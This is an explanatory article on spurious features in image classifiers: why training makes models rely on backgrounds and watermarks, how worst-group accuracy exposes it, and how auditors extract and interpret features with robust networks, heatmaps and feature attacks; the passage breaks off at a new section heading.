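# Spurious features in image models: finding them from errors and reducing dependence on them

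## Spurious features and what an audit looks for

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "otter" or "plate". Engineers train it on a large set of labelled pictures, and it learns to use whatever in them helps predict the label. That often includes things the label does not name, such as the water around an otter, the food on a plate, or a watermark in the corner. Researchers call these spurious features. A classifier that depends on a spurious feature works as long as the feature and the label occur together, but tends to fail when one occurs without the other.

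The textbook example of a spurious feature is the background in pictures of cows and camels. People mostly photograph cows in barns or green pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can tell them apart fairly well from the background alone. But Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* that the background has no causal connection to the animal. Anyone could assemble a set of cow and camel pictures in which background and animal aren't linked, and a classifier that relied on grass and sand would do badly on it. An audit means finding out which spurious features a model depends on and then reducing that dependence.

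### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour at each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. The penultimate layer, just before the class scores, matters most for an audit. In ResNet-50, a network used in much of the work on spurious features, this layer produces 2,048 numbers per image. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call each of these numbers a neural feature. Some neural features respond to things a person can recognise, such as flowers, wires or open ground, though it takes some work to find out which.

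What happens after that is simple arithmetic. Write $r_j(x)$ for the activation (the value) of neural feature $j$ on image $x$. Every class $i$ has its own weight $w_{ij}$ for every neural feature, and the score of the class is the weighted sum

$$s_i(x) = b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j(x),$$

where $b_i$ is a constant. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction. Suppose that one neural feature responds to water, that its activation on some photograph is 3, and that its weight for "otter" is 0.8 (the numbers are invented). The water then adds 2.4 to the otter score, whether or not there is an otter in the picture.

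Training sets these weights, along with those of all the earlier layers. The standard procedure, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training images:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_k, y_k)).$$

Here $x_k$ is an image, $y_k$ is its label, and $\ell$ is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low score. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the spurious attribute does not appear in the objective, so the loss does not penalize a model for getting the right label from the background.

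### Core, spurious and overemphasised features

Singla and Feizi define a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that is likely to occur with the object but isn't part of it. For example, a bird's head is a core feature for "drake", while fingers are a spurious feature for "band aid" because many photographs show band aids on a hand, but a band aid can also appear without one, such as in its box.

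*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) defines a spurious feature as one that is causally unrelated to the class but tends to occur with it. Food tends to appear with plates, for example, but an empty plate should not cause a misclassification. The paper also describes overemphasised features, which do belong to the class but which the model relies on so heavily that it fails when they are missing. A buckle is good evidence for a purse, but a model that overemphasises buckles misses purses without them. The two faults need different repairs, because a plate classifier could ignore food without losing any feature that belongs to plates, whereas a purse classifier should still make some use of buckles.

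The definitions are slightly imprecise. Read strictly, "always a part of the object" would exclude the buckle, since many purses lack one. Singla and Feizi had crowd workers decide whether a feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, which is a looser test and much easier to apply. A spurious feature can also be useful. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of a lit matchstick, where the glare of the flame can hide the stick completely. The flame is then the best evidence left in the picture, even though it is spurious by their definition. A person has to decide whether a model should ignore such a feature.

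The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) notes that water is spurious for "otter" but not for "lakeshore" in ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It also reports a single neural feature that responds to flowers and is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Another neural feature, which probably responds to mountains, is core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot".

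In the formula for the class score, all classes share the activation $r_j$, but each has its own weight $w_{ij}$. Deleting the water feature to fix errors on otters would therefore make the network worse at recognizing lakeshores. The fault is in the weight that connects water to "otter", so an audit has to keep its records by class-feature pair.

### Waterbirds and its four groups

Most research on the problem uses datasets with one known spurious feature, so that researchers can check their results against a known answer. The most common is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans, puffins and grebes, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The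 water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the background is spurious for both classes.

There are 4,795 training images, 1,199 validation images (for comparing settings during development) and 5,794 test images. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues put half the birds of each kind on land and half on water, so that the background doesn't predict the kind of bird.

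A group is the set of images that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images, and the approximate sizes of the others follow from the 95% rule. The table below gives the group sizes and the accuracy of two hypothetical classifiers. One uses only the background, and the other relies mostly on the bird but also uses the background.

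| | Training images | Share of training set | Background-only classifier | Made-up model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,490 | 72.8% | 100% | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | about 185 | 3.8% | 0% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,065 | 22.2% | 100% | 95% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 60% |
| **Average accuracy** | | | 95% | 96.9% |
| **Average group accuracy** | | | 50% | 83.5% |
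| **Worst-group accuracy** | | | 0% | 60% |

The last three rows are the measures that the literature reports. If $a_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ and $p_g$ is that group's share of the training set, then

- average accuracy is $\sum_g p_g\, a_g$, so that large groups count for more;
- average group accuracy is the plain mean of the four $a_g$;
- worst-group accuracy is the smallest $a_g$.

The background-only classifier uses no information about the birds, yet its average accuracy is 95%. Waterbirds on land count for so little in that average that a model could misclassify all of them and lose only 1.2 percentage points.

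Real networks behave much like the made-up one. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the standard way, it reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on its worst group. It scored 100% on the training images in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem either. The effect also appears in photographs without pasted birds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the label is hair colour and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, the same kind of network reached 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% on its worst group.

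Papers do not always compute "average" accuracy the same way. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training set, to undo the balancing of the test set. Darbinyan and colleagues report overall accuracy on the test set, apparently without reweighting. They trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed ResNet-50 and got 83.1% overall and 60.2% on the worst group. The models also differ, so the weighting may not explain the whole gap between 97.3% and 83.1%. Still, the nearly identical worst-group figures suggest that average accuracy is a poor guide to the problem.

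### The horse and the wolf

PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs, contains a spurious feature that nobody planted, unlike the one in Waterbirds. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that did very well on the dataset's horse pictures. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique for summarising an image, rather than a deep network. For certain horse pictures, heatmaps, which are overlays that show which parts of an image support a prediction, highlighted a small tag in the lower left corner naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. Cutting it out made the "horse" prediction much weaker, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

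A deep network tuned on the same photographs did not rely on the tag, and its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. But it recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the image borders, which was added only because the network needed square inputs.

The wolf classifier comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, a method for explaining single predictions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists it with the horse tag as a popular example, but the two are quite different as evidence because the wolf classifier was made bad on purpose. Its makers hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

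The experiment tested whether people would notice that a model might be relying on snow, a spurious feature. The experimenters showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw explanations that marked the image regions behind each prediction, 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is decent evidence, though from a small sample, that explanations help people spot a spurious feature. The experiment did not measure how often models learn to rely on snow by themselves.

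### One problem under several names

The "Clever Hans" in the title of the paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues was a horse. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he seemed to have learned to understand human language, but closer examination showed that he was reading subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see the questioner's face. In machine learning, the name now refers to any model that solves its task through an unintended cue.

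"Shortcut learning" means much the same thing. Other names describe only one aspect of the problem. "Group robustness" or "subgroup robustness" refers to the goal of even accuracy across groups. "Simplicity bias" refers to one suspected cause, the tendency of networks to favour simple patterns over complex ones. Delzer and Bender complain that researchers mostly cite work from their own community, although they all share the same goal. A search under any single name will therefore miss a good part of the literature.

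### Why an ordinary test set hides the fault

Engineers normally judge a model on a test set, a part of the collection that they keep out of training. If they split the collection at random, the test set has the same spurious patterns as the training set. Horse pictures carry the tag about as often in both, so responding to the tag raises the model's score on both. Delzer and Bender describe how scores stay high through model selection and evaluation, and accuracy drops only when the model is used on data from another source, such as chest X-rays from a hospital with different markers.

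*Why Should I Trust You?* reports a measurement of this from text rather than images. The task was to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, in a collection full of giveaways such as author names and headers. One classifier was trained on the original messages, and another on a version from which people had removed many of the giveaways. On the collection's own test set, the first scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. On newly collected web pages about the same two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so choosing by test accuracy would have selected the model that did worse on the new pages.

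Worst-group accuracy would expose this kind of fault, but only to someone who already knows which groups to compare. With Waterbirds that is easy, since its makers chose the spurious feature themselves. Nobody hands over such a list for an ordinary collection of photographs, and the horse tag went unnoticed for years in a set that many people used. An audit therefore has to start by finding the features:

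1. **Extract features.** Describe each image by attributes that a person can look at and name, and decide for each class which are core and which are spurious.
2. **Correlate errors.** Look for features whose presence or absence goes with an unusually high error rate.
3. **Test dependence.** Change the feature in the image and see whether the prediction changes, as with the tag on the Ferrari.
4. **Retrain.** Refit all or part of the model so that it depends less on the feature.
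5. **Check.** Measure accuracy again, group by group, on images where the feature and the label no longer go together.

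## Why training makes a model depend on spurious features

Standard training minimizes average loss, which sometimes requires relying on the background. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common in a training set and that a classifier has two cues to tell them apart. The core cue, the animal's outline, matches the label in 95% of the images, and the background matches it in 98%. The cues are independent given the label, so misleading backgrounds are equally common among cows with and without a clear outline.

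Each cue should get a weight equal to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times it is right for every time it is wrong:

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94 \ \text{(core)}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} \approx 3.89 \ \text{}.$$

The best possible predictor adds each weight to the score of the class that the cue points to. If the outline points to "cow" and the background to "camel", then "camel" wins by 0.95, which amounts to a 72% chance of being right. The predictor therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree. In 10,000 images, that works out as follows:

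| Background | Core cue | Images | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches the label | matches the label | 9,310 | correct |
| matches the label | misleads | 490 | correct |
| misleads | matches the label | 190 | wrong |
| misleads | misleads | 10 | wrong |

The classifier scores 98% overall and 0% on the 200 images where the background misleads. A classifier that used only the outline would score 95% both overall and on those 200 images, so ignoring the background lowers average accuracy by three points. If we balance the training set so that half the cows and half the camels stand on grass, the log-odds of the background become $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, the outline decides every case, and accuracy is 95% in every group.

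*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that in regression models there is a trade-off between test loss and dependence on the spurious part of the input, so a spurious correlation can improve performance on data from the same source.

This explanation is incomplete, because an animal's shape is usually enough to determine the label. A core cue that is always right has infinite log-odds, so the best predictor would ignore the background. Networks often use the background anyway, and researchers have proposed several reasons.

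### Simplicity bias

One proposal is that training picks up simple cues first, which leaves too little error to drive the learning of complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A single cut is enough when the two classes lie on opposite sides of a point along some coordinate, but the boundary needs more pieces when the classes alternate in bands, which the paper calls slabs.

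A small network trained on one linear coordinate and one three-slab coordinate, either of which is enough to classify the examples, provably ends up using only the linear one. In the three-slab coordinate, one class sits in the middle and the other at both ends. A higher value therefore favours neither class on average, and early in training the updates to the slab weights mostly cancel out. Every example moves the linear weight in the same direction, so the linear coordinate soon classifies nearly everything correctly. The loss is then close to zero, and the slab weights stay near their random starting values.

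Shah and colleagues stacked handwritten digits on small photographs. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. One of their networks scored 95.4% when given only the photographs. Four standard architectures trained on the stacked images all reached 100%. Shuffling the photographs between images then had no effect on their predictions, while shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance.

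The bias can even lower accuracy on data from the same source. In another experiment, the simple coordinate predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex one predicted it perfectly. The networks still used only the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on test data. Without that coordinate in the data, they reached 100%. If log-odds determined which features the networks used, they would have used the complex coordinates, so this mechanism is separate from the one in the cow and camel example.

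It is less clear how far the result applies to photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work relied on semi-synthetic datasets because it had no general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, but it is still only a hypothesis that grass is "simpler" than a cow. The all-or-nothing outcome also seems specific to constructed data, since experiments with last-layer retraining have found that networks trained in the standard way on photographs learn core features as well as spurious ones.

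### Geometric and statistical skews

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why a linear classifier would still use the background when neither of these explanations applies. In their tasks, the core cue always predicts the label correctly, a linear classifier can use that cue, and the background predicts the label correctly only some of the time.

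If we plot the core cue (−1 or +1) on the horizontal axis and the background on the vertical axis, the four groups are the corners of a rectangle. Under some conditions, gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step, converges to the max-margin classifier, the boundary farthest from the nearest training points. For a rectangle, this is the vertical line down the middle, which ignores the background however rare the minority groups are. This makes it puzzling that trained models depend on the background.

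Real images differ from the four corners in one important way, which gives rise to what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. The max-margin classifier is also the one with the smallest weights that still give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In experiments on digits and photographs, the weights needed to fit the images by core features alone grew with the number of images, perhaps because a larger set contains more unusual ones. There are then two ways to fit the training set:

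- Use only core features for all the images, which takes large weights. Call their size $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$.
- Use the background for the majority, and core features only as far as the minority requires. The minority is small, so the core weights needed for it, $\lVert w_{\min}\rVert$, are small too.

When the minority is small enough, the second way is cheaper, and the max-margin classifier uses it. With $r = \lVert w_{\min}\rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ and a background coded as −1 or +1, the background's weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

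$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.01, the background's weight is at least 0.8. Swapping the background then lowers an image's score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an image whose score was only the required 1. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, so a swap lowers the score by at most 0.22.

The statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time, and it affects even the four-corner data. At the start, all images have about the same loss and affect the weights about equally. If the background agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the images, the first step moves its weight in proportion to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is 0.96 for the 98% background of the cow and camel example. Later steps correct this slowly because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's contribution,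 relative to that of the core features, shrinks only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. Halving it means squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million.

To test whether the frequency of a spurious feature matters in itself, researchers made two copies of a set of images, one in which the feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then repeated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Repetition adds no new data points, so the geometry of the data stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still depended more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced one, both for digits and for photographs with a coloured line. This is good evidence that frequency matters even when the geometry doesn't change. The theorems on this effect, however, cover only linear classifiers.

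### Large networks memorise the minority

Small groups have little influence on the average loss. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that giving these groups more weight works for small models but fails for large ones. In Waterbirds, this would mean counting each waterbird on land about 62 times as heavily as a landbird on land, to make up for the difference in numbers.

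When a ResNet-10 was trained on CelebA at widths from 1 to 96, with each group's loss weighted by the inverse of its size, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. As the width grew, training error fell to zero, but worst-group test error rose above 60% while average test error improved. A Waterbirds experiment varied the number of random features in a simple classifier built on a fixed network. The best model had only 90 features and a worst-group test error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training image did no better than 42.4%. Without the reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

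One explanation is that when the feature a large model relies on gives the wrong label for an image, the model can still fit that image by memorising details that occur in no other image. Each memorised image makes the weights larger, and training favours small weights, so it tends to find the solution that memorises the fewest images. In the cow and camel example, a model that relies on the background has to memorise the 200 images where the background misleads. Relying on the outline would mean memorising 500 images, so training favours the background. If the backgrounds were balanced, relying on them would mean memorising 5,000 images, and training would favour the outline.

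A small model cannot memorise the minority images, so if training gives them extra weight, the model has to find a pattern that works for them too. Delzer and Bender write in their 2026 study that a network easily overfits the few minority images, so these images do not stop it from learning the shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues also give a proof for a linear model, but it assumes that the majority outnumbers the minority by at least 2,000 to 1, far more than in Waterbirds. Their simulations are more convincing for ordinary datasets. With 3,000 synthetic examples and a 90% majority, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at around 55%. When the groups were equal in size, or when noise replaced the spurious feature, large models did better than small ones.

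If the number of images to memorise is what matters, discarding majority images should work better than reweighting them. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model. The two models had about the same average error.

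In theory, reweighting makes no difference once a model that can fit all its training data has trained for long enough. Repeating images is a form of reweighting, yet it clearly affected the networks in the ten-to-one experiment, probably because Nagarajan and colleagues studied networks that stopped training earlier.

### A few hard images do much of the damage

If spurious features save a model from memorising, they should matter most in images whose core features are hard to learn. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) tested this in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 photographs and scored each image early in training by the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Then they drew a line through the centre of each of 100 images from one class, which is 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set, and trained a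 new network. At test time they drew the same line on every image of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

Almost all of the test images changed class when the 100 training images were the hardest ones, but almost none did when the training images were the easiest, even with a larger line. With easy images, the network depended on the line in the first half of training and then largely stopped, while with hard images the dependence stayed or grew.

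The first pattern is hard to reconcile with the extreme form of simplicity bias, because the line was just as simple in both cases. This pattern resembles a statistical skew that later training corrects. The second pattern fits the memorising account better, because without the line the network would have had to fit each hard image some other way.

The result also held for a spurious feature that was already in the photos rather than drawn onto them. Mulchandani and Kim took portraits from CelebA in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses, and trained a network to tell men from women. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not improve it.

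Removing such images only after a network has trained on them may not reduce its dependence on the spurious pattern. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), a network trained for 70 epochs (passes through the data) with the spurious examples and then for another 70 without them, and its dependence on the pattern remained about the same.

However, deleting hard images is not always safe. In the CelebA experiment, images with glasses were spread evenly over the range of difficulty. But when a spurious feature is as common as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, images with it are easy, and the hardest images are mostly those without it. Deleting the hardest images would then remove the minority that contradicts the shortcut. For Waterbirds, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels to remove hard images only from the majority groups. Worst-group accuracy rose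 from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%.

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) supports the caution with a broader comparison of ways to choose a small training subset, using ten datasets with known spurious features. On all five datasets with detailed results, a difficulty score of the same kind as Mulchandani and Kim's picked out minority images better than chance. Keeping difficult images could therefore make a subset less biased, but models trained on such subsets were not reliably more robust, so the share of minority images evidently isn't the only thing that affects robustness. In comparisons of trained models, biases vary more by class than by model, which suggests that the data is a large part of the cause.

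### Feature contamination

All the explanations so far concern cues that predict the label in the training set. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks also learn background features that don't predict the label, and that this explains failures that spurious correlations can't.

In their mathematical model, each input is a sum of core features, whose sign depends on the label, and background features, whose strength is independent of the label:

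$$x = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} y\, z_j m_j + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j m_j .$$

Here $y$ is the label (−1 or +1), each $m_j$ is a feature, and $z_j$ is its strength, which is between 0 and 1 in training. The core features predict the label perfectly. At test time, the strengths of the background features become negative.

Training can make an image network depend on the background because the units in most such networks are ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative. An example from one class increases a unit's background weights, and an example from the other class decreases them. In a linear network, these changes cancel. But an example on which a ReLU outputs zero does not change that unit's weights, and as training goes on, each unit comes to be active mainly for one class. The changes to its weights then come mostly from that class and no longer cancel, so the background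 starts to contribute to the unit's activation. When the background changes at test time, the activation drops even though the core features are all present. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in a two-layer ReLU network and not in a linear one.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence from real networks starts with CLIP, a large pretrained model that performs unusually well on new kinds of images. They trained a fresh network of the same architecture to reproduce CLIP's internal representation of each training image, then fitted a linear classifier on top of each network. The copy did about as well as the original on familiar data, but on several variants of ImageNet it closed only about half the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and CLIP, and it did even worse on two other datasets. They argue that spurious correlations can't explain the shortfall, because any correlation present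 in CLIP's representation should affect both networks equally.

One weakness of that argument is that the copy was only trained to match CLIP on the copy's own training images. If cows in those images mostly stand on grass, the copy could have learned to produce CLIP's representation of a cow partly from the grass. That would be an ordinary spurious correlation, with CLIP's representation in place of the label. The experiment shows convincingly that a good training target isn't enough, but it doesn't establish why.

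### What happens when the correlation is gone

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for a background that has no connection with the label. The log-odds argument implies that a model should ignore it. The upper bound of Nagarajan and colleagues also goes to zero as the groups approach equal size, and in the simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, large models stop being a disadvantage. Feature contamination predicts that a network will learn the background anyway. Simplicity bias gives a model no reason to use a background that predicts nothing, but *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that this bias can still harm some groups in balanced data if they are more complex for the model than others.

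The CelebA result supports the correlation accounts, at least for that kind of failure. After the groups were cut to equal size, worst-group error was 15.1% and average error 11.1%, a much smaller gap than standard training leaves. But this is not a fair test of feature contamination, because worst-group accuracy measures performance on familiar attributes in rare combinations, such as men with blond hair, whereas Zhang and colleagues' theory concerns backgrounds unlike any in the training set.

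Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs so that most were bluish and a few were greenish, with no relation between tint and animal. When every test image was greenish, a ResNet lost at least 20 points of accuracy. They traced the loss to a hidden correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which a person would not see in the pictures. The loss also looks like what feature contamination, a theory that appeared four years later, would predict. So even a carefully randomised tint did not settle which account is right, and a drop in accuracy on unfamiliar images is not by itself evidence for either.

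## Extracting features and identifying what they show

Before anyone can connect a model's errors to features, they need a list of features and a value for each one on every image. The list limits what the audit can find. If it includes snow but not watermarks, errors that come from a watermark will look like random mistakes. Such a list usually comes from one of five sources:

| Source of features | Cost | Coverage | What the features describe |
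|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes labelled by people | High, because someone has to label every image | Only what people thought of in advance | The data |
| Image-text embeddings | Low, one written phrase per attribute | Whatever someone writes down and the embedding model can recognise | The data |
| Concept bottlenecks | High, with labels for every concept and a special classifier | Only the concepts on the list | The audited model, if it is itself a bottleneck |
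| Neural features of a robust network | One specially trained network, then a few pictures to inspect per feature | Patterns that the robust network learned | The data, unless the robust network is the one under audit |
| Sparse autoencoders | One extra network, trained on unlabelled activations | Recurring patterns in those activations | Whichever model the activations came from |

Human labels are the easiest to interpret. Waterbirds comes with labels for the background, and CelebA with labels for attributes such as glasses. Most datasets have no such labels, so people would have to list the attributes and then label every image. Singla and Feizi add that people can miss a serious fault this way, because the model may use an attribute nobody thought to list.

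Image-text embeddings avoid most of the labelling, though someone still has to think of the features to look for. A model trained on captioned pictures turns phrases and photographs into lists of numbers in the same format, so the similarity between a photograph and the phrase "rippling water" can serve as the photograph's score for that feature. Wang and colleagues mention this as a way to run their method without human annotators.

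A concept bottleneck is a classifier that first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes the class from them. The concepts are part of the model, so an engineer can overwrite one and see whether the prediction changes. But Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, points out that fixed concepts are restrictive when the relevant cues are local, entangled or hard to list in full. An engineer who already has an ordinary ResNet would also have to build a different model to use this method.

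With robust networks and sparse autoencoders, nobody has to list anything beforehand. The patterns come out of training, and people name them afterwards.

### Features from a robust network

A robust network learns from images that an algorithm has altered slightly to make them harder to classify. Its training objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\rho}\ell(h_\theta(x'),y)\right].$$

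For each image $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximization searches for the altered image $x'$ on which the network $h_\theta$ has the highest loss. The outer minimization then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower that loss. The radius $\rho$ limits the distance between $x$ and $x'$, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all the colour values.

Singla and colleagues' method for explaining failures, Barlow, uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in this way with a radius of 3. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 3 is enough to turn three black pixels white. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, it changes each value by about 0.008, or two steps on the usual 256-step scale, which hardly anyone would notice.

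Robust training makes the network's features easier to visualise. In a standard network, tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in a neural feature. An algorithm that edits an image to increase the feature will find those changes, and the result looks like the original image with some noise. A robustly trained network is less sensitive to such changes, so the algorithm has to make visible ones, such as adding more of whatever the feature responds to.

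Earlier work cited by Singla and colleagues is consistent with this theory, but their own comparison is limited. They took the five classes on which a standard network made the most errors, visualised one feature per class from each kind of network, and judged by eye that the robust network's features were much easier to interpret. They left a comparison using human subjects to later research.

The robust network is also a much worse classifier. On ImageNet's training photographs of purses, its error rate was 73%, compared with 31% for the standard ResNet-50. Barlow therefore lets people deploy a different model. It runs every image through the robust network once, records the 2,048 activations of the penultimate layer, and compares them with the errors of whichever model is being audited.

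Because the features come from a separate, robustly trained network, they describe the images and not necessarily anything inside the audited model. Suppose the audited model makes more errors on monasteries when a robust feature for greenery is low. It may depend on greenery, or on something that tends to come with it, such as a view from farther away. The list of features can also be incomplete, because a standard network may use a faint pattern that the robust network has been trained to ignore. Nagarajan and colleagues found a hidden colour correlation of this kind in their tinted images of cats and dogs.

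Adversarial training is slow and needs a lot of data, but an auditor doesn't have to repeat it for every dataset. Wang and colleagues kept a robust ImageNet network fixed and fitted only a new linear layer on top of it, which takes minutes. On Waterbirds, they found features that respond only to the background. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs not designed to contain spurious features, they found features showing a suit and tie for "male", pink for "female" and glasses for "Indian".

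### Photographs, heatmaps and feature attacks

A neural feature has no label, so a person has to work out what it responds to. The simplest way is to look at the images that activate it most. Barlow shows six of them, and Singla and Feizi show five. Often this isn't enough, because photographs of the same scene have a lot in common. In one of Barlow's examples, the top images all contained sky, water and ground, and any of the three could have caused the high activation.

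A heatmap narrows this down by location. In a ResNet-50, each neural feature is the average of a coarse grid of values, its feature map. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid has 7 by 7 cells, so that

$$r_j(x)=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{u=1}^{7}\sum_{v=1}^{7}A_j(u,v),$$

where $A_j(u,v)$ is the value of the map for feature $j$ at row $u$ and column $v$. To make the heatmap, a program rescales the grid to run from 0 to 1, stretches it to the size of the image and lays it over the picture in colour. In the example with sky, water and ground, the heatmaps covered the ground.

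Each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so a heatmap cannot separate things that are close together. The rescaling also removes information about strength, so a peak value of 10 in one picture gets the same colour as a peak value of 0.1 in another.

Heatmaps can also leave more than one reading open. For one feature, they covered a monkey's body in the first picture, its tail in the second and its face in the third. Another feature's heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires. In such cases, a feature attack can help. It starts from the photograph $x_0$ and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the feature fastest:

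$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x r_j(x_t).$$

Singla and colleagues used a step size $\eta$ of 1 and 500 steps, and limited the total change to 500. If they measured that limit in the same way as the training radius, it had no effect, because an all-black image and an all-white one are only about 388 apart. The attack is meant to change the image enough for a person to see what was added. It amplified the limbs and tail against a green background for the monkey, and the wires for the cougar.

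Wang and colleagues also look at the images of a class that activate the feature least, a check that needs no artificial images. For a background feature of "waterbird", the lowest-activation images show birds on land. If the suspected cue is in all the top images and none of the bottom ones, the guess is probably right, or at least close.

Feature visualisations, which are artificial images optimised from random noise to activate a unit strongly, can be misleading about how a network processes photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if such an image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. They found that ordinary networks process visualisations and photographs largely along different paths. They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations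 show arbitrary patterns while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. From a theoretical analysis, they concluded that visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only when one already knows a lot about the network.

It is unclear how far this applies to feature attacks. An attack starts from a real photograph and uses a robust network, so the altered picture may stay closer to what the network normally processes. But Barlow came out three years before this check existed, and the argument for robust features rests mostly on how good the pictures look, which Geirhos and colleagues distrust as evidence. It seems safest to use an attack to choose between interpretations that the photographs already suggest. An attack is weak evidence if it shows something that appears in none of the photographs.

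### Whether people could tell what a feature was

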